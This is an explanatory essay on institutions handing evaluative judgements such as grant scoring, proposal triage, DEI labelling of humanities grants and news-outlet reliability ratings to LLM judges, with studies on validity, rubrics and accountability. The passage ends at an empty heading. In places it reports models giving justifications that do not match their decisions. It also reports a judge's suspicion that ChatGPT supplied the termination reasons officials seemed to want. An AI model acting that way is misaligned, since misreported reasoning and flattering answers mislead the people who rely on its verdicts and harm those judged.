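# Delegating evaluative judgement to AI systems in institutional decisions

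## What it means to delegate an evaluative judgement

An institution delegates an evaluative judgement to an AI system when it has the system give a verdict on how good, credible, deserving or suitable something is, and then acts on that verdict. Employers do this with job applications, and research funders have begun to do it with grant proposals.

A funder might offer money for "excellent and feasible research" and receive 1,000 proposals. That phrase is the funder's standard, the norm it says it applies. Normally, two or three academics would read each proposal and a panel would rank them. Instead, a staff member might ask a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and responds to instructions in ordinary language, to give each proposal one score out of ten for excellence and another for feasibility. An LLM instructed to score, rank or classify material against stated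 criteria is called an LLM judge.

The staff member will probably want to break excellence down into criteria, the specific considerations that go into applying a standard, such as the originality of the idea and the rigour of the method. A written list of criteria with guidance on how to rate each is a rubric. Some criteria are hard to observe, so a measurable feature, called a proxy, stands in for them, such as the number of earlier papers for the ability of the team. A proxy can mislead, since a team can publish a great deal and still be wrong for the project. The staff member also has to pick a decision interface, the form in which to request the verdict. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tried six on résumés: a yes/no decision, a grade on an ordered scale, a numerical score, a rubric with one rating per qualification, a comparison of two candidates, and a ranking of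 a whole list. If the funder drops every proposal that scores below five, five is the cut-off.

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and Osborne (2026) had six openly downloadable LLMs score 2,267 recent applications to two UK research councils, and compared the results with the scores of the original reviewers and panel members. Only the "vision" and "approach" sections were available, so the models did not score the full applications.

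### Descriptions and verdicts

A model can describe a proposal by stating that the project lasts three years or that the budget covers two postdoctoral researchers. If it calls the proposal "excellent", it is evaluating it. *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (Robbins, 2020) sorts machine outputs into descriptive, thick evaluative and thin evaluative ones. When a system classifies a photograph, to use Robbins's example, the labels "man" and "black bag" are descriptive. "Suspicious" is thick because it both describes how someone looks or behaves and condemns it. "Bad" is thin because calling an action bad implies hardly any description of it, whereas calling it selfish also implies that the agent put their own interests first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains.

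On this scheme, "feasible" is a thick term. Calling a proposal feasible means that its staff, time and methods are adequate for its aims, and also counts in its favour. "Excellent" is close to thin because it can apply to two projects with almost nothing in common.

In practice, evaluative judgements differ from factual ones in how they can be checked. If a system labels an image as containing a cat, anyone can look at the image, and if it labels a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can test the claim. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that no comparable check exists for "good candidate", since reasonable hiring committees disagree about which considerations count and how much. A successful hire doesn't prove the verdict right either, because the person may have been a poor choice who happened to do well, or someone better may have been in the pool. Grant proposals are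 even harder to check, because most rejected projects never run and so produce no results. Thelwall and colleagues could measure how closely a model agrees with reviewers, which is useful but only compares one verdict with another.

The distinction between descriptive and evaluative outputs is less clear than Scott Robbins needs it to be in *What machines shouldn't do* (2025). He would have the machine label a person as "loitering" and "solitary" and leave a human to conclude "suspicious", but "loitering" already hints that the person has no good reason to be there. Selection matters too. A model that lists every weakness in a proposal's methods and none of the strengths has only described the proposal, yet any reader will come away with a low opinion of it. So it seems better to treat the distinction as one of degree, and to consider an output's role in the decision process as well as its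 wording. Robbins argues that nobody should delegate evaluative outputs to machines at all, but the distinction is useful even to someone who rejects that conclusion.

### Rules and standards

Institutions often leave much of the meaning of "excellent" open on purpose. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule, such as "applicants must have received their doctorate within the past seven years", has its content in advance, while a standard gets part of its content only when someone applies it to a case. Rules typically take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply because somebody has to decide afresh what they require. An institution with thousands of similar cases therefore has a reason to do the work once, by writing a rule.

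LLMs change this calculation. Each additional verdict on "excellence" costs very little, so a funder can keep the open-ended word and still get through thousands of proposals. Because the word doesn't specify what makes a proposal excellent, the members of a panel supply the criteria, argue over them, and can tell an applicant afterwards how they understood the word. A model's criteria come from the wording of its instruction and whatever its training has attached to that wording, and quite possibly no one at the funder will ever work out what they were.

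Roy and colleagues describe delegation as assigning a task together with limits on the delegate's authority. A recruiter who recognises that an unusual course of training satisfies a job requirement is interpreting evidence. Waiving the requirement is a different act, and may need an administrator's permission. This boundary is fairly easy to see when the delegate applies a rule, but less clear when it applies a standard. Suppose a model gives systematically lower excellence scores to projects that use interviews rather than statistics. It has waived no requirement and broken no instruction, but it has in effect added a requirement that the funder never adopted.

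### Four degrees of delegation

How much any of this matters depends on what the institution lets the verdict do. In the grant case there are roughly four possibilities.

- The model gathers material. It extracts the budget, summarises the methods or lists related projects, and people do all the judging (with the caveat above about selective description).
- The model advises. Its score or report sits beside those of human reviewers, who can ignore it.
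- The model triages. Its verdict sorts proposals into those that get full human attention and those that do not.
- The model decides. The verdict takes effect without anyone looking at the case.

Real projects mix these kinds of delegation. *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, an announcement from the Open University's Knowledge Media Institute, lists four roles that its researchers will test on funded and unfunded UK applications: triaging low-quality proposals, acting as a third reviewer, synthesising other reviewers' opinions, and scoring single criteria such as originality with specialised "agents". The last three are forms of advice, though a synthesis that a panel reads in place of the original reviews has much more influence than one extra review.

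Triage leaves the choice of winners to people, but it can be the most consequential step for the proposals it removes. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish funder, has piloted an algorithm on its biomedical programme that, as Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer describe it, detects immature proposals before peer review and suggests their removal to a human overseer. In one recent round it flagged 122 of 714 applications, according to the news digest Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. Experts judged the other 592 on their merits. The outcome for the 122 depended on the flag and on a later check in which two human reviewers look at whether the rejection was fair (as Science|Business reported), a narrower question than whether the proposal is among the best.

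The two kinds of error also have different consequences. If triage lets a weak proposal through, peer reviewers will probably catch it. If it removes a strong one and the check misses it, no later stage can correct the mistake. Suppose the funder with 1,000 proposals can pay for 50, and the model removes 200, five of which would have won after full review. For the funder, the triage works well, because 97.5% of the removals were correct and the next five proposals on the list, probably almost as good, take the vacant places. But a tenth of the applicants who should have won get nothing, and neither they nor the funder will find out that they would have won. An advisory score with the same error rate would do less harm, because the reviewers of those five proposals could have disagreed with it.

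### From formulas to instructions in words

The idea that a procedure might judge people better than an expert does is much older than LLMs. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies that compared the forecasts of clinicians and other professionals with those of simple statistical formulas, on outcomes such as success in training or reoffending. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes added that even a crude formula, which simply adds up sensible variables with equal weights, tends to beat the expert's overall impression. Dawes thought that people are good at picking out and coding what matters in a case but bad at combining it, so he used the formula only for the combining.

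Meehl's comparisons needed an outcome to check against, such as a grade or a relapse. They show that formulas are good at predicting such outcomes, but they don't settle who should say what counts as excellent research. People often cite these results in favour of delegating judgement in general, which goes beyond what the comparisons tested.

Later systems learned the weights, and often the variables too, from records of past cases. One example is the recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped after it showed bias against women, which Robbins cites as a harmful case of delegated evaluation. Another, largely, is the "la Caixa" algorithm, which the foundation trained on successful applications from earlier years. In these systems, past decisions replace the written standard. Accounts of the "la Caixa" tool show how easily the concept being judged shifts. Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer write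 of "immature" proposals, while the digest refers to proposals with a low chance of success. A mature proposal can still be unlikely to win, and an excellent one can be unlike anything the foundation has funded before.

With an LLM judge, an institution no longer needs an archive of past decisions, so it can score submissions to a call on a new topic the same afternoon. The model takes in free text directly, so it also selects and codes the variables, which Dawes had left to people. It can write a justification as well, although Roy and colleagues found that the models they tested often gave reasons that did not match their decisions.

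The less obvious change is that the institution can now type its standard straight into the system. Previously, someone had to name the variables before a formula could run, or choose the outcome to predict before a trained scoring system could run. Either step forced at least one person to commit to some view of what the institution was looking for. A system told to "rate this proposal for excellence from 1 to 10" returns a number even if no one has thought about what excellence means.

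### Where institutions use it in 2026

General surveys of AI adoption are of little help in estimating how often institutions delegate evaluative judgement. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, quoted by Roy and colleagues, 88% of respondents reported regular use of AI in at least one business function, but that would include a firm that uses a chatbot to draft marketing emails. Roy and colleagues observe that a growing share of deployments gives the model an evaluative role, such as reviewing contracts against company guidelines or screening job applicants, but they don't quantify that share. Evidence from single institutions is less complete but more reliable.

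Research funding is the best documented area, partly because funders publish what they do. Funders also have a motive to delegate, because they are receiving more applications. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports increases ranging from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The institute's researchers allow for several explanations but think AI-assisted writing has played a significant part. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Malthusian trap" in which AI-assisted proposals outpace the capacity of human reviewers.

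Funders' responses vary a lot. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* reports that "la Caixa" has moved from its pilot to systematic pre-screening and is exploring means of redress for the applicants it removes. The stated plans of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body, are more cautious. According to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*, the AI part of the reforms starts with a retrospective trial, which will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions that people made. A *Science* headline about rejections by "AI triage", listed in the University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*, suggests that one UK funder has gone further. The Estonian Research Council also plans a test, although its head told the broadcaster ERR's *Prorektor* that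 it has decided nothing yet.

The largest example by number comes from scientific publishing. The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* describes a company that scored 57,455 biology preprints for originality and validity. Its founder, Oded Rechavi, estimates that even a shallow reading takes eight hours and that each paper needs three readers, or about 1.4 million hours of expert time in total. The claim that the scores track quality comes from the company's own white paper. Rechavi hopes to help the committees that decide on jobs and grants, which usually disregard preprints. Pedro Beltrao, a biologist outside the company, thought the score might be an interesting proxy but said that nobody should use it to evaluate careers.

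### The path of a delegated judgement

The judgement goes through similar steps in all these settings, as one proposal from the imagined call shows. The funder announces a standard, "excellent and feasible research". Someone turns the standard into an instruction, with or without a rubric. The model returns a verdict, say four out of ten. A cut-off or ranking based on that score eliminates the proposal. A programme officer reviews the removals, perhaps with the score visible. The applicant then receives an email and asks why, and someone at the funder has to answer.

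At each step, one can ask which criteria the funder intended, which ones the instruction included, and which ones affected the score.

Delegation also raises the question of accountability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, raised this question about the Estonian plan, according to ERR News' *Prorector*. She pointed out that human experts are personally responsible for their assessments, must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and risk their reputations. She asked how anyone could meaningfully challenge a decision that rests on an AI system's output.

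The remaining question is whether the funder is still applying the standard it announced. Moora worried that researchers would start writing for the algorithm's assumptions rather than presenting their ideas in the way that best supports a substantive evaluation. If they do, the funder can keep promising money for excellent research in the same words while the proposals and the scores both drift away from that standard.

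## Turning an institution's standard into instructions and labels

Before a model can score proposals as "excellent and feasible research", someone has to put those words into a form that the model can use. Social scientists do something similar when they measure abstract things such as democracy. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier divide the task into four levels, which Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply to LLM judges. The background concept is everything that people might mean by a word. The systematized concept is the one definition that somebody adopts. The measures are the procedures for producing scores, and the fourth level is the scores themselves. For the imagined funder, the levels look like this:

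| Level | Example | Who chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background concept | Everything that scientists and officials might mean by "feasible" | The board that put the word in the call |
| Systematized concept | "The team can start as soon as the money arrives" | Programme staff, or nobody |
| Measure | A rubric and prompt, or the labels that a trained system learns from | Staff or a vendor; the experts who supplied the labels |
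| Score | Seven out of ten | The model |

The people in the last column have very different authority. A board can defend its choice of words in public, whereas the person who writes the prompt may work for a vendor and never have sat on a panel. Often nobody makes the second choice, because a staff member can ask for a feasibility score without defining "feasibility".

### Two rubrics for "feasible"

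How an institution defines a standard such as feasibility can decide which project gets funded. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) describe two projects on AI-driven news systems. One would study how such systems serve a language with few speakers. The project has no established dataset, agreed measure of success or partner in the news business, so its first year might go into creating the conditions for research. The other would study a widely used English-language system, and its team already has data, measures and preliminary results. Trattner and LaRosa write that a panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but that if readiness keeps deciding the competition, the lack of earlier research on the first language will keep it poorly studied.

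The essay doesn't specify the rest of either plan, so suppose the small-language team budgets for collecting data, agreeing on a measure and recruiting a newsroom, and will publish the dataset even if no newsroom joins. Suppose also that the English team gets its data from the company that runs the system, and that its proposal mentions the company could withdraw access but includes no plan for that. Here are two rubrics for "feasible", with up to three points per item.

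| Rubric and item | Small language | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Readiness:** the team already has the data | 0 | 3 |
| Researchers agree on how to measure success | 0 | 3 |
| The team has preliminary results | 0 | 3 |
| *Total* | *0* | *9* |
| **Robustness:** the plan names what the project lacks or could lose | 3 | 1 |
| It sets aside time and money to deal with this | 3 | 0 |
| The project leaves something useful if that fails | 2 | 1 |
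| *Total* | *8* | *2* |

With a cut-off of five, each rubric removes the project that the other keeps. This reversal depends on the details of the example, since the English team would do well on both rubrics if it had a signed data agreement and a fallback. A funder would have good reason to use the first rubric if it needs results within two years, and the second if it worries about plans failing.

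The readiness rubric may also measure past success in winning grants, which the funder doesn't want to reward. Trattner and LaRosa cite a 2018 study of Dutch research funding by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, which compared early-career applicants just above and just below a funding threshold. Their review scores were nearly identical, yet over the next eight years the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied less often, and the study covers only one country. Still, if earlier funding leads to later funding, an applicant's data and preliminary results partly reflect whether they won grants before.

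### Why agreement does not establish validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept its users say it measures. Reliability is the degree to which a procedure gives similar scores when repeated. Two reviewers who apply the readiness rubric to these proposals would probably agree on nearly every point, and so would two reviewers who apply the robustness rubric. Both pairs are reliable but reach opposite conclusions, so the funder can't tell from the agreement within each pair which rubric captures feasibility.

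The usual test of an LLM judge has the same gap. Researchers compare the model's scores with human scores, and if the two correlate, they treat the model as a substitute for the humans. Thelwall and colleagues' comparison with grant reviewers is evidence of this type. Chehbouni and colleagues classify this as convergent validity, meaning that a measure correlates with another measure of the same concept. The correlation is informative only if the other measure is valid.

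An institution's standard can change when it is turned into instructions for a model. This has happened with SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings that researchers often use to check LLM judges. The original raters judged fluency by the quality of individual sentences, on a five-point scale, while looking at five summaries at once. One later study gave its model a three-point scale and a definition that included spelling and punctuation. Another repeated the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. A third gave no definition. All three had the model rate "fluency", but it's hard to say what a correlation with the original ratings would establish.

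Correlation can mislead in other ways too. It may look artificially high when the human raters are very unsure, according to work by Elangovan and colleagues that the paper cites. A model might also match the human scores by tracking a different quality that correlates with the intended one.

The computer scientists Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach describe several other tests. Content validity concerns whether a measure covers every relevant aspect of the concept. The readiness rubric lacks it if feasibility includes coping with setbacks, which the rubric omits. Discriminant validity concerns whether the score also picks up something else, such as earlier funding. The funder would test predictive validity by comparing scores with what the funded projects delivered. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the scores, such as whether some languages never get studied.

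*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) turns these concerns into a documentation scheme for anyone who uses an LLM judge. Its 45 questions are spread across five cards, which cover the context, the evaluation criteria, prototyping, the technical pipeline and the evaluation of the results. Users have to write down what the criteria miss, whose values they reflect, and whether the concept should be evaluated at all. They also try the judge on a small set of cases, including hard ones, before running it on the full set.

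The scheme's most useful point for institutions is probably that validity applies to an interpretation of scores in a particular context. A judge that worked for one funder's fellowships may not be valid for another funder's laboratory grants, even if the vendor says it is.

The cards' designers worked from three uses (summarising text, safety training and labelling data) and warn that the scheme may not generalise. They report no test of whether people who fill in the cards build better judges. The scheme also begins with the systematized concept and leaves out the background concept. A funder that had already settled on readiness could therefore answer most of the questions without noticing that it had a choice, although the question about what the criteria miss might prompt it to notice.

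### When the model settles the meaning

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) examines what happens when nobody chooses between a term's legitimate interpretations. In ambiguity collapse, an LLM settles on one of them, bypassing the ways people normally argue about a meaning and justify it. The paper counts two kinds of openness, ambiguity and vagueness. "Feasible" is ambiguous because it can mean ready or robust. If a funder picks readiness, the word is still vague, because nobody has fixed how much preliminary data is enough. A good rubric can remove the ambiguity, but some borderline cases will remain, and the model will still have to classify them.

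They describe a range of harms, four of which directly affect institutional decisions. One is that the power to decide what a word means moves to people who aren't accountable for the decision. In a US insurance dispute about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", Judge Kevin Newsom consulted an LLM, which returned a confident yes. Other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge who adopts a meaning ordinarily justifies it in public, and later courts can criticise or distinguish the decision. The company that built the model has no duty to justify the model's answer to the parties.

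Deliberation can also stop too early. Researchers who sort interview passages into themes argue over the ones that don't fit and sometimes label them "miscellaneous". These passages often lead them to revise the themes. If an LLM assigns the passages, the researchers may never have that argument. A grant panel that receives finished feasibility scores could likewise miss the arguments that would lead it to revise its idea of feasibility.

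Value choices can also go unnoticed, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call normative smuggling. In their example, a manager gives an LLM a stack of CVs and asks which candidate is the most qualified. "Qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or teamwork. The model returns a name, and the manager may take it for an objective finding when it depends on a preference among these qualities that the manager might not share.

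Yes-or-no labels also hide borderline cases. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible has passages that could count, and a thoughtful librarian would explain the arguments for and against removing it. If the list records only a yes or a no, its readers can't tell that the book was a difficult case.

One objection is that people do all of this too, as when panels settle on one meaning of "feasible" every year. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that a model applies its reading at a much larger scale, that users more often take its output as final, and that institutional decisions usually have identifiable authors and a procedure for contesting them. The last point is truer of courts than of many grant panels, whose reasoning can be as hard to trace as a model's. The paper offers examples but no measurements,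 so it doesn't establish how often these harms occur.

Simply making models agree wouldn't help. When He and colleagues had several models apply the written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses in training, the models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what benefits humanity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think unanimity might have been worse, since it would have hidden disagreement among reasonable people.

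### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government terminated more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and grantees sued. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how officials had picked the grants. The government had first produced a record of 27 documents that did not mention AI, and the details emerged only after she ordered it to hand over more.

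President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. Justin Fox, of the administration's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then looked for further grants to terminate among those rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the applications.

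ChatGPT returned "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with an explanation that summarised the project and ended with "#DEI". It also gave the DEI label to a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and a plan to digitise flap books from a medical history library. Its explanation for the flap-book plan was that it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". When lawyers showed this explanation to Michael McDonald, then the NEH's acting chairman, he agreed that it mischaracterised the grant.

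The term "DEI" came from the President's orders. Fox used it in the prompt without defining it, and ChatGPT produced the labels. Fox then combined these labels with the staff ratings to make the lists of grants to terminate. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had been involved. He asked DOGE to spare the grants whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

It's less clear why ChatGPT gave these answers. The words "at all" meant that even a slight connection was enough, and a study of the Uyghurs does have some connection to inclusion, but the plastics project has no obvious one. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to terminate, and had supplied them, but she reports no test of this in her opinion.

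It is also unclear how much ChatGPT's answers mattered. DOGE used keyword searches too, and its staff told the NEH that they were targeting any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. DOGE may have used ChatGPT more to supply reasons for the terminations than to choose which grants to terminate.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to carry them out. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it did not excuse the government, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). The Spokesman-Review's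 *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reported that the government had to rescind the termination letters but did not have to pay out the money immediately.

These grounds would hold even if the government had defined DEI carefully and the model had applied the definition perfectly, because officials with no power to cancel grants would still have cancelled them for their viewpoint. The case is good evidence of how an institution can skip the definition entirely, but much weaker evidence of how well ChatGPT classifies text.

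### Rules that nobody adopted

Fox's prompt worked much like a rule, since he applied the same test to every description, and nobody outside could object to it beforehand. The legal scholar Danielle Citron described this problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008). US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before it binds anyone. Citron argued that programmers who turn a policy into code have to interpret it and fill its gaps, and that they sometimes distort it. Because the system then applies their version to everyone, they have in effect made new rules without a mandate and without the public process. One of her examples was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had coded eligibility rules that departed from the law.

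LLMs make part of this problem worse. In Colorado, an auditor could in principle open the code and compare it with the statute. An auditor can't make that comparison with a prompt that contains only the term "DEI", because no one wrote down the rule the model applies. Changing a rule also takes far less work than it did in 2008. Fox could have changed his in a few seconds by deleting "at all". A detailed rubric gives outsiders a text to inspect, but they would still have to check whether the model follows it.

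Systems that learn from past cases get their standard from labels instead. Developers often call expert labels "ground truth" and measure a system's accuracy against them. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), by Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf, is a field study of how managers at a major US hospital evaluated five AI tools. All five had performed well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them out.

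The researchers explain this by distinguishing know-what from know-how. A label records what an expert concluded, even if tentatively, but not the skilled work experts do to deal with uncertainty. A doctor who is unsure about a scan can look up the patient's history or ask a colleague, and the label will show only the diagnosis.

Grant decisions probably lose even more information when reduced to labels. A label of "funded" or "not funded" doesn't record whether the panel doubted the method, or whether the one member who knew the field persuaded the others. A system could reproduce such labels very accurately without learning much about how the panel recognised a good project.

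Labels also depend on who assigns them. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work by Patton and others that found strong disagreement between annotators who were familiar with gang-related activity and annotators who weren't. If a developer hires one of these groups, that group's view becomes the ground truth.

### Stating what matters first

A defender of delegation can reply that a model is useful to an institution partly because using one forces people to decide what they mean. Two panel members may use "feasible" in different senses for years without noticing, because they only have to agree on a ranking. If they have to write a rubric, they'll probably notice the first time they try. The pilot phase in *LLJ Cards* builds on the same experience in data labelling, where people often discover in a small trial that their guidelines are ambiguous or incomplete, and then revise them.

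Gur-Arieh and colleagues recognise this effect but count it as a possible harm. They cite Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller, who observed that machine learning makes policymakers state their objectives explicitly, which exposes trade-offs and can break up a consensus that depended on loose wording. A funder's board may have agreed on "excellent and feasible" because each member could read it differently. Applicants still seem better off on balance with an explicit standard, since they can dispute a rubric more easily than an unwritten compromise.

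The defence also works only if someone writes the standard down. DOGE could have defined DEI but didn't, and ChatGPT produced answers anyway.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report one way to find gaps in a written standard. Dave Wilner describes a content moderation pipeline in which a model judges each case several times, under different paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the policy's writers, who can clarify the text. A funder could do the same with five wordings of "feasible" and discuss the proposals whose scores varied most.

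Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, goes further by having people state what matters before they consult the model. Her tool is for judging AI systems' answers. An expert reads some of the answers in random order, without the systems' names. The expert highlights passages and notes what a good answer needs. Each point becomes a "nugget", a single checkable item that the expert marks as must have, should have or avoid. The LLM may tidy the wording but may not add criteria. It then searches all the answers for matches.

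Before committing to a nugget, the expert can preview which answers would match it and reword it if it matches too many or too few. This helps because people tend to refine their standards as they go through cases, so a list they write in advance rarely reflects their final view.

A grant panel might start with a few sample proposals and write nuggets such as "says what the team will do if a partner withdraws", so that every criterion would have an identifiable author. A model can check whether a proposal includes a fallback plan, but deciding whether the plan is any good is another evaluative judgement. A fixed list could also penalise a proposal whose strength nobody on the panel had anticipated.

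Dietz presents a prototype but does not report testing whether it leads to better evaluations. The prototype also relies on the model to interpret the criterion as the expert meant it. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues cite a study by Hu and others in which LLMs frequently used their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

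## What criteria a language model applies when it judges

Even with a rubric, a model's scores may depend on things the rubric doesn't list. Researchers can look for these by asking the model for its reasons, or by changing one feature of a case and checking whether the verdict changes. The second method is usually more informative, because a model can state reasons that had no effect on its verdict.

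### Six models and 2,286 news outlets

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models label news outlets as reliable or unreliable. They compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose raters follow explicit rules about editorial standards, transparency and factual accuracy. They wanted to know how models evaluate things in general, and used news because experts had already rated the outlets. For each outlet, the models received the text of its homepage but no definition of "reliable".

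NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models agreed with it on 85 to 97% of the unreliable ones. They were less accurate about the reliable ones, particularly GPT-4o mini, which rejected 32% of them, and Llama 4 Maverick, which rejected 35%. Almost half of this sample was unreliable. Unreliable outlets may be rarer in practice, in which case a larger share of the rejections would be mistakes. If a library used Llama 4 Maverick to check 1,000 outlets, of which only 50 were unreliable, the model would reject about 330 reliable outlets at the same error rate, and more than 85% of its rejections would be mistakes.

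Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service, also has a middle grade. The models often matched its ratings for over 90% of the outlets with low or high credibility. But GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rated about three-quarters of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly. The models applied different thresholds for "reliable", and nobody had given them one to use.

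Among the outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models also mistakenly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues think the likely explanation is that extremist rhetoric and misinformation occur together in the training text, so a model rates a legitimate conservative newspaper as unreliable because it shares some vocabulary with conspiracy sites. They don't interpret the pattern as a partisan preference.

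Each model also supplied keywords to explain its labels. "Local news" was common for reliable outlets, and "trump", "biden" and "deep state" were common for unreliable ones. Keywords that only summarised the homepages overlapped much more between the two groups, which suggests that both cover similar topics. Politicians' names are a poor criterion of reliability, since national newspapers print them too. A model that used such names as a proxy could still be right fairly often if unreliable sites print them more.

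In another test, the researchers removed the homepage and gave the models only the web address. Gemini's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. Precision is the share of a model's assignments to a category that are correct, and recall is the share of the outlets in that category that the model finds. If 100 outlets are unreliable and a model flags 120, 90 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.82.

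### The same procedure for people and agents

Loru and colleagues then put a model and a group of people through matching steps. They split the model's work among agents, each a separate instance of Gemini 2.0 Flash. One agent picked five of six criteria and ranked them before it had any page to read. Two more fetched the homepage and up to two articles. Five agents then rated one criterion each from 1 to 5, and a last agent read their assessments and gave a verdict.

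The human participants were 50 Italian speakers without training in credibility assessment, who came to a laboratory in Rome. Each participant picked and ranked five criteria, browsed the websites of six outlets, rated each site and answered whether it was reliable. The participants covered 37 outlets in total, but the comparison included only 27 because some sites blocked automated downloads.

The agents rejected every outlet that NewsGuard rated unreliable and many that it rated reliable. The participants' verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected 77% of the outlets that the participants called reliable.

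Agents and people both ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also consistently put ownership transparency, meaning whether a site declares who owns and funds it, among their top three criteria. People rarely selected it and often placed it last. They cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. The other two criteria were whether the site names its authors and whether it offers diverse perspectives.

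### How well the evidence supports "epistemia"

Loru and colleagues use the term epistemia for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. A model's verdict reads as if someone had checked the outlet, but it may only reflect which names and words usually accompany "reliable". In the abstract, they write that models "may rely" on such associations, but in the conclusion they state more firmly that models operate through them "rather than genuine contextual interpretation".

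The test with web addresses supports part of this, because a model given only an address can't have checked the page. But the test doesn't show that a model ignores a page it is given, and Gemini's score improved when it had the page. Relying on reputation can also be reasonable, since an experienced media researcher could justifiably rate many outlets from their names alone. A name can mislead, though, if a new owner has filled a respected newspaper with propaganda, or if a careful new site never appears in the training text. Pairing one outlet's homepage with another's address would show whether the model's verdict follows the page or the address.

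The comparison with people is weaker evidence. The researchers suggest that participants put factual accuracy first because they reason about content, while the agents put it first because of patterns learned in training. Yet both made the same choice, and the participants then judged reliability with roughly chance accuracy. The experiment shows neither that the people deliberated carefully nor that the model didn't. NewsGuard's raters, who could have shown how experts apply the standard, did not go through the procedure.

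If anything, the agents' ranking looked more professional than the participants'. Fact-checkers often leave a site to find out who is behind it, a habit known as lateral reading, and Loru and colleagues note the resemblance. The agents could have learned to list ownership without weighing it properly. The ranking can't show whether they did, because it records what a judge names as important before seeing a case, and the verdict may depend on something else. The participants' rankings varied more than the agents', as one would expect when comparing 50 different people with repeated runs of one model.

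The keywords have a similar weakness because a model writes them as part of its answer. Loru and colleagues describe them as indirect evidence and warn that the study's sample limits how far the results generalise.

The firmest finding is that several models rejected too many reliable outlets, and right-leaning ones more often than others. Missing information may partly explain even this pattern, because a homepage often doesn't show a correction policy or the other things that NewsGuard examines. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

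### The general argument

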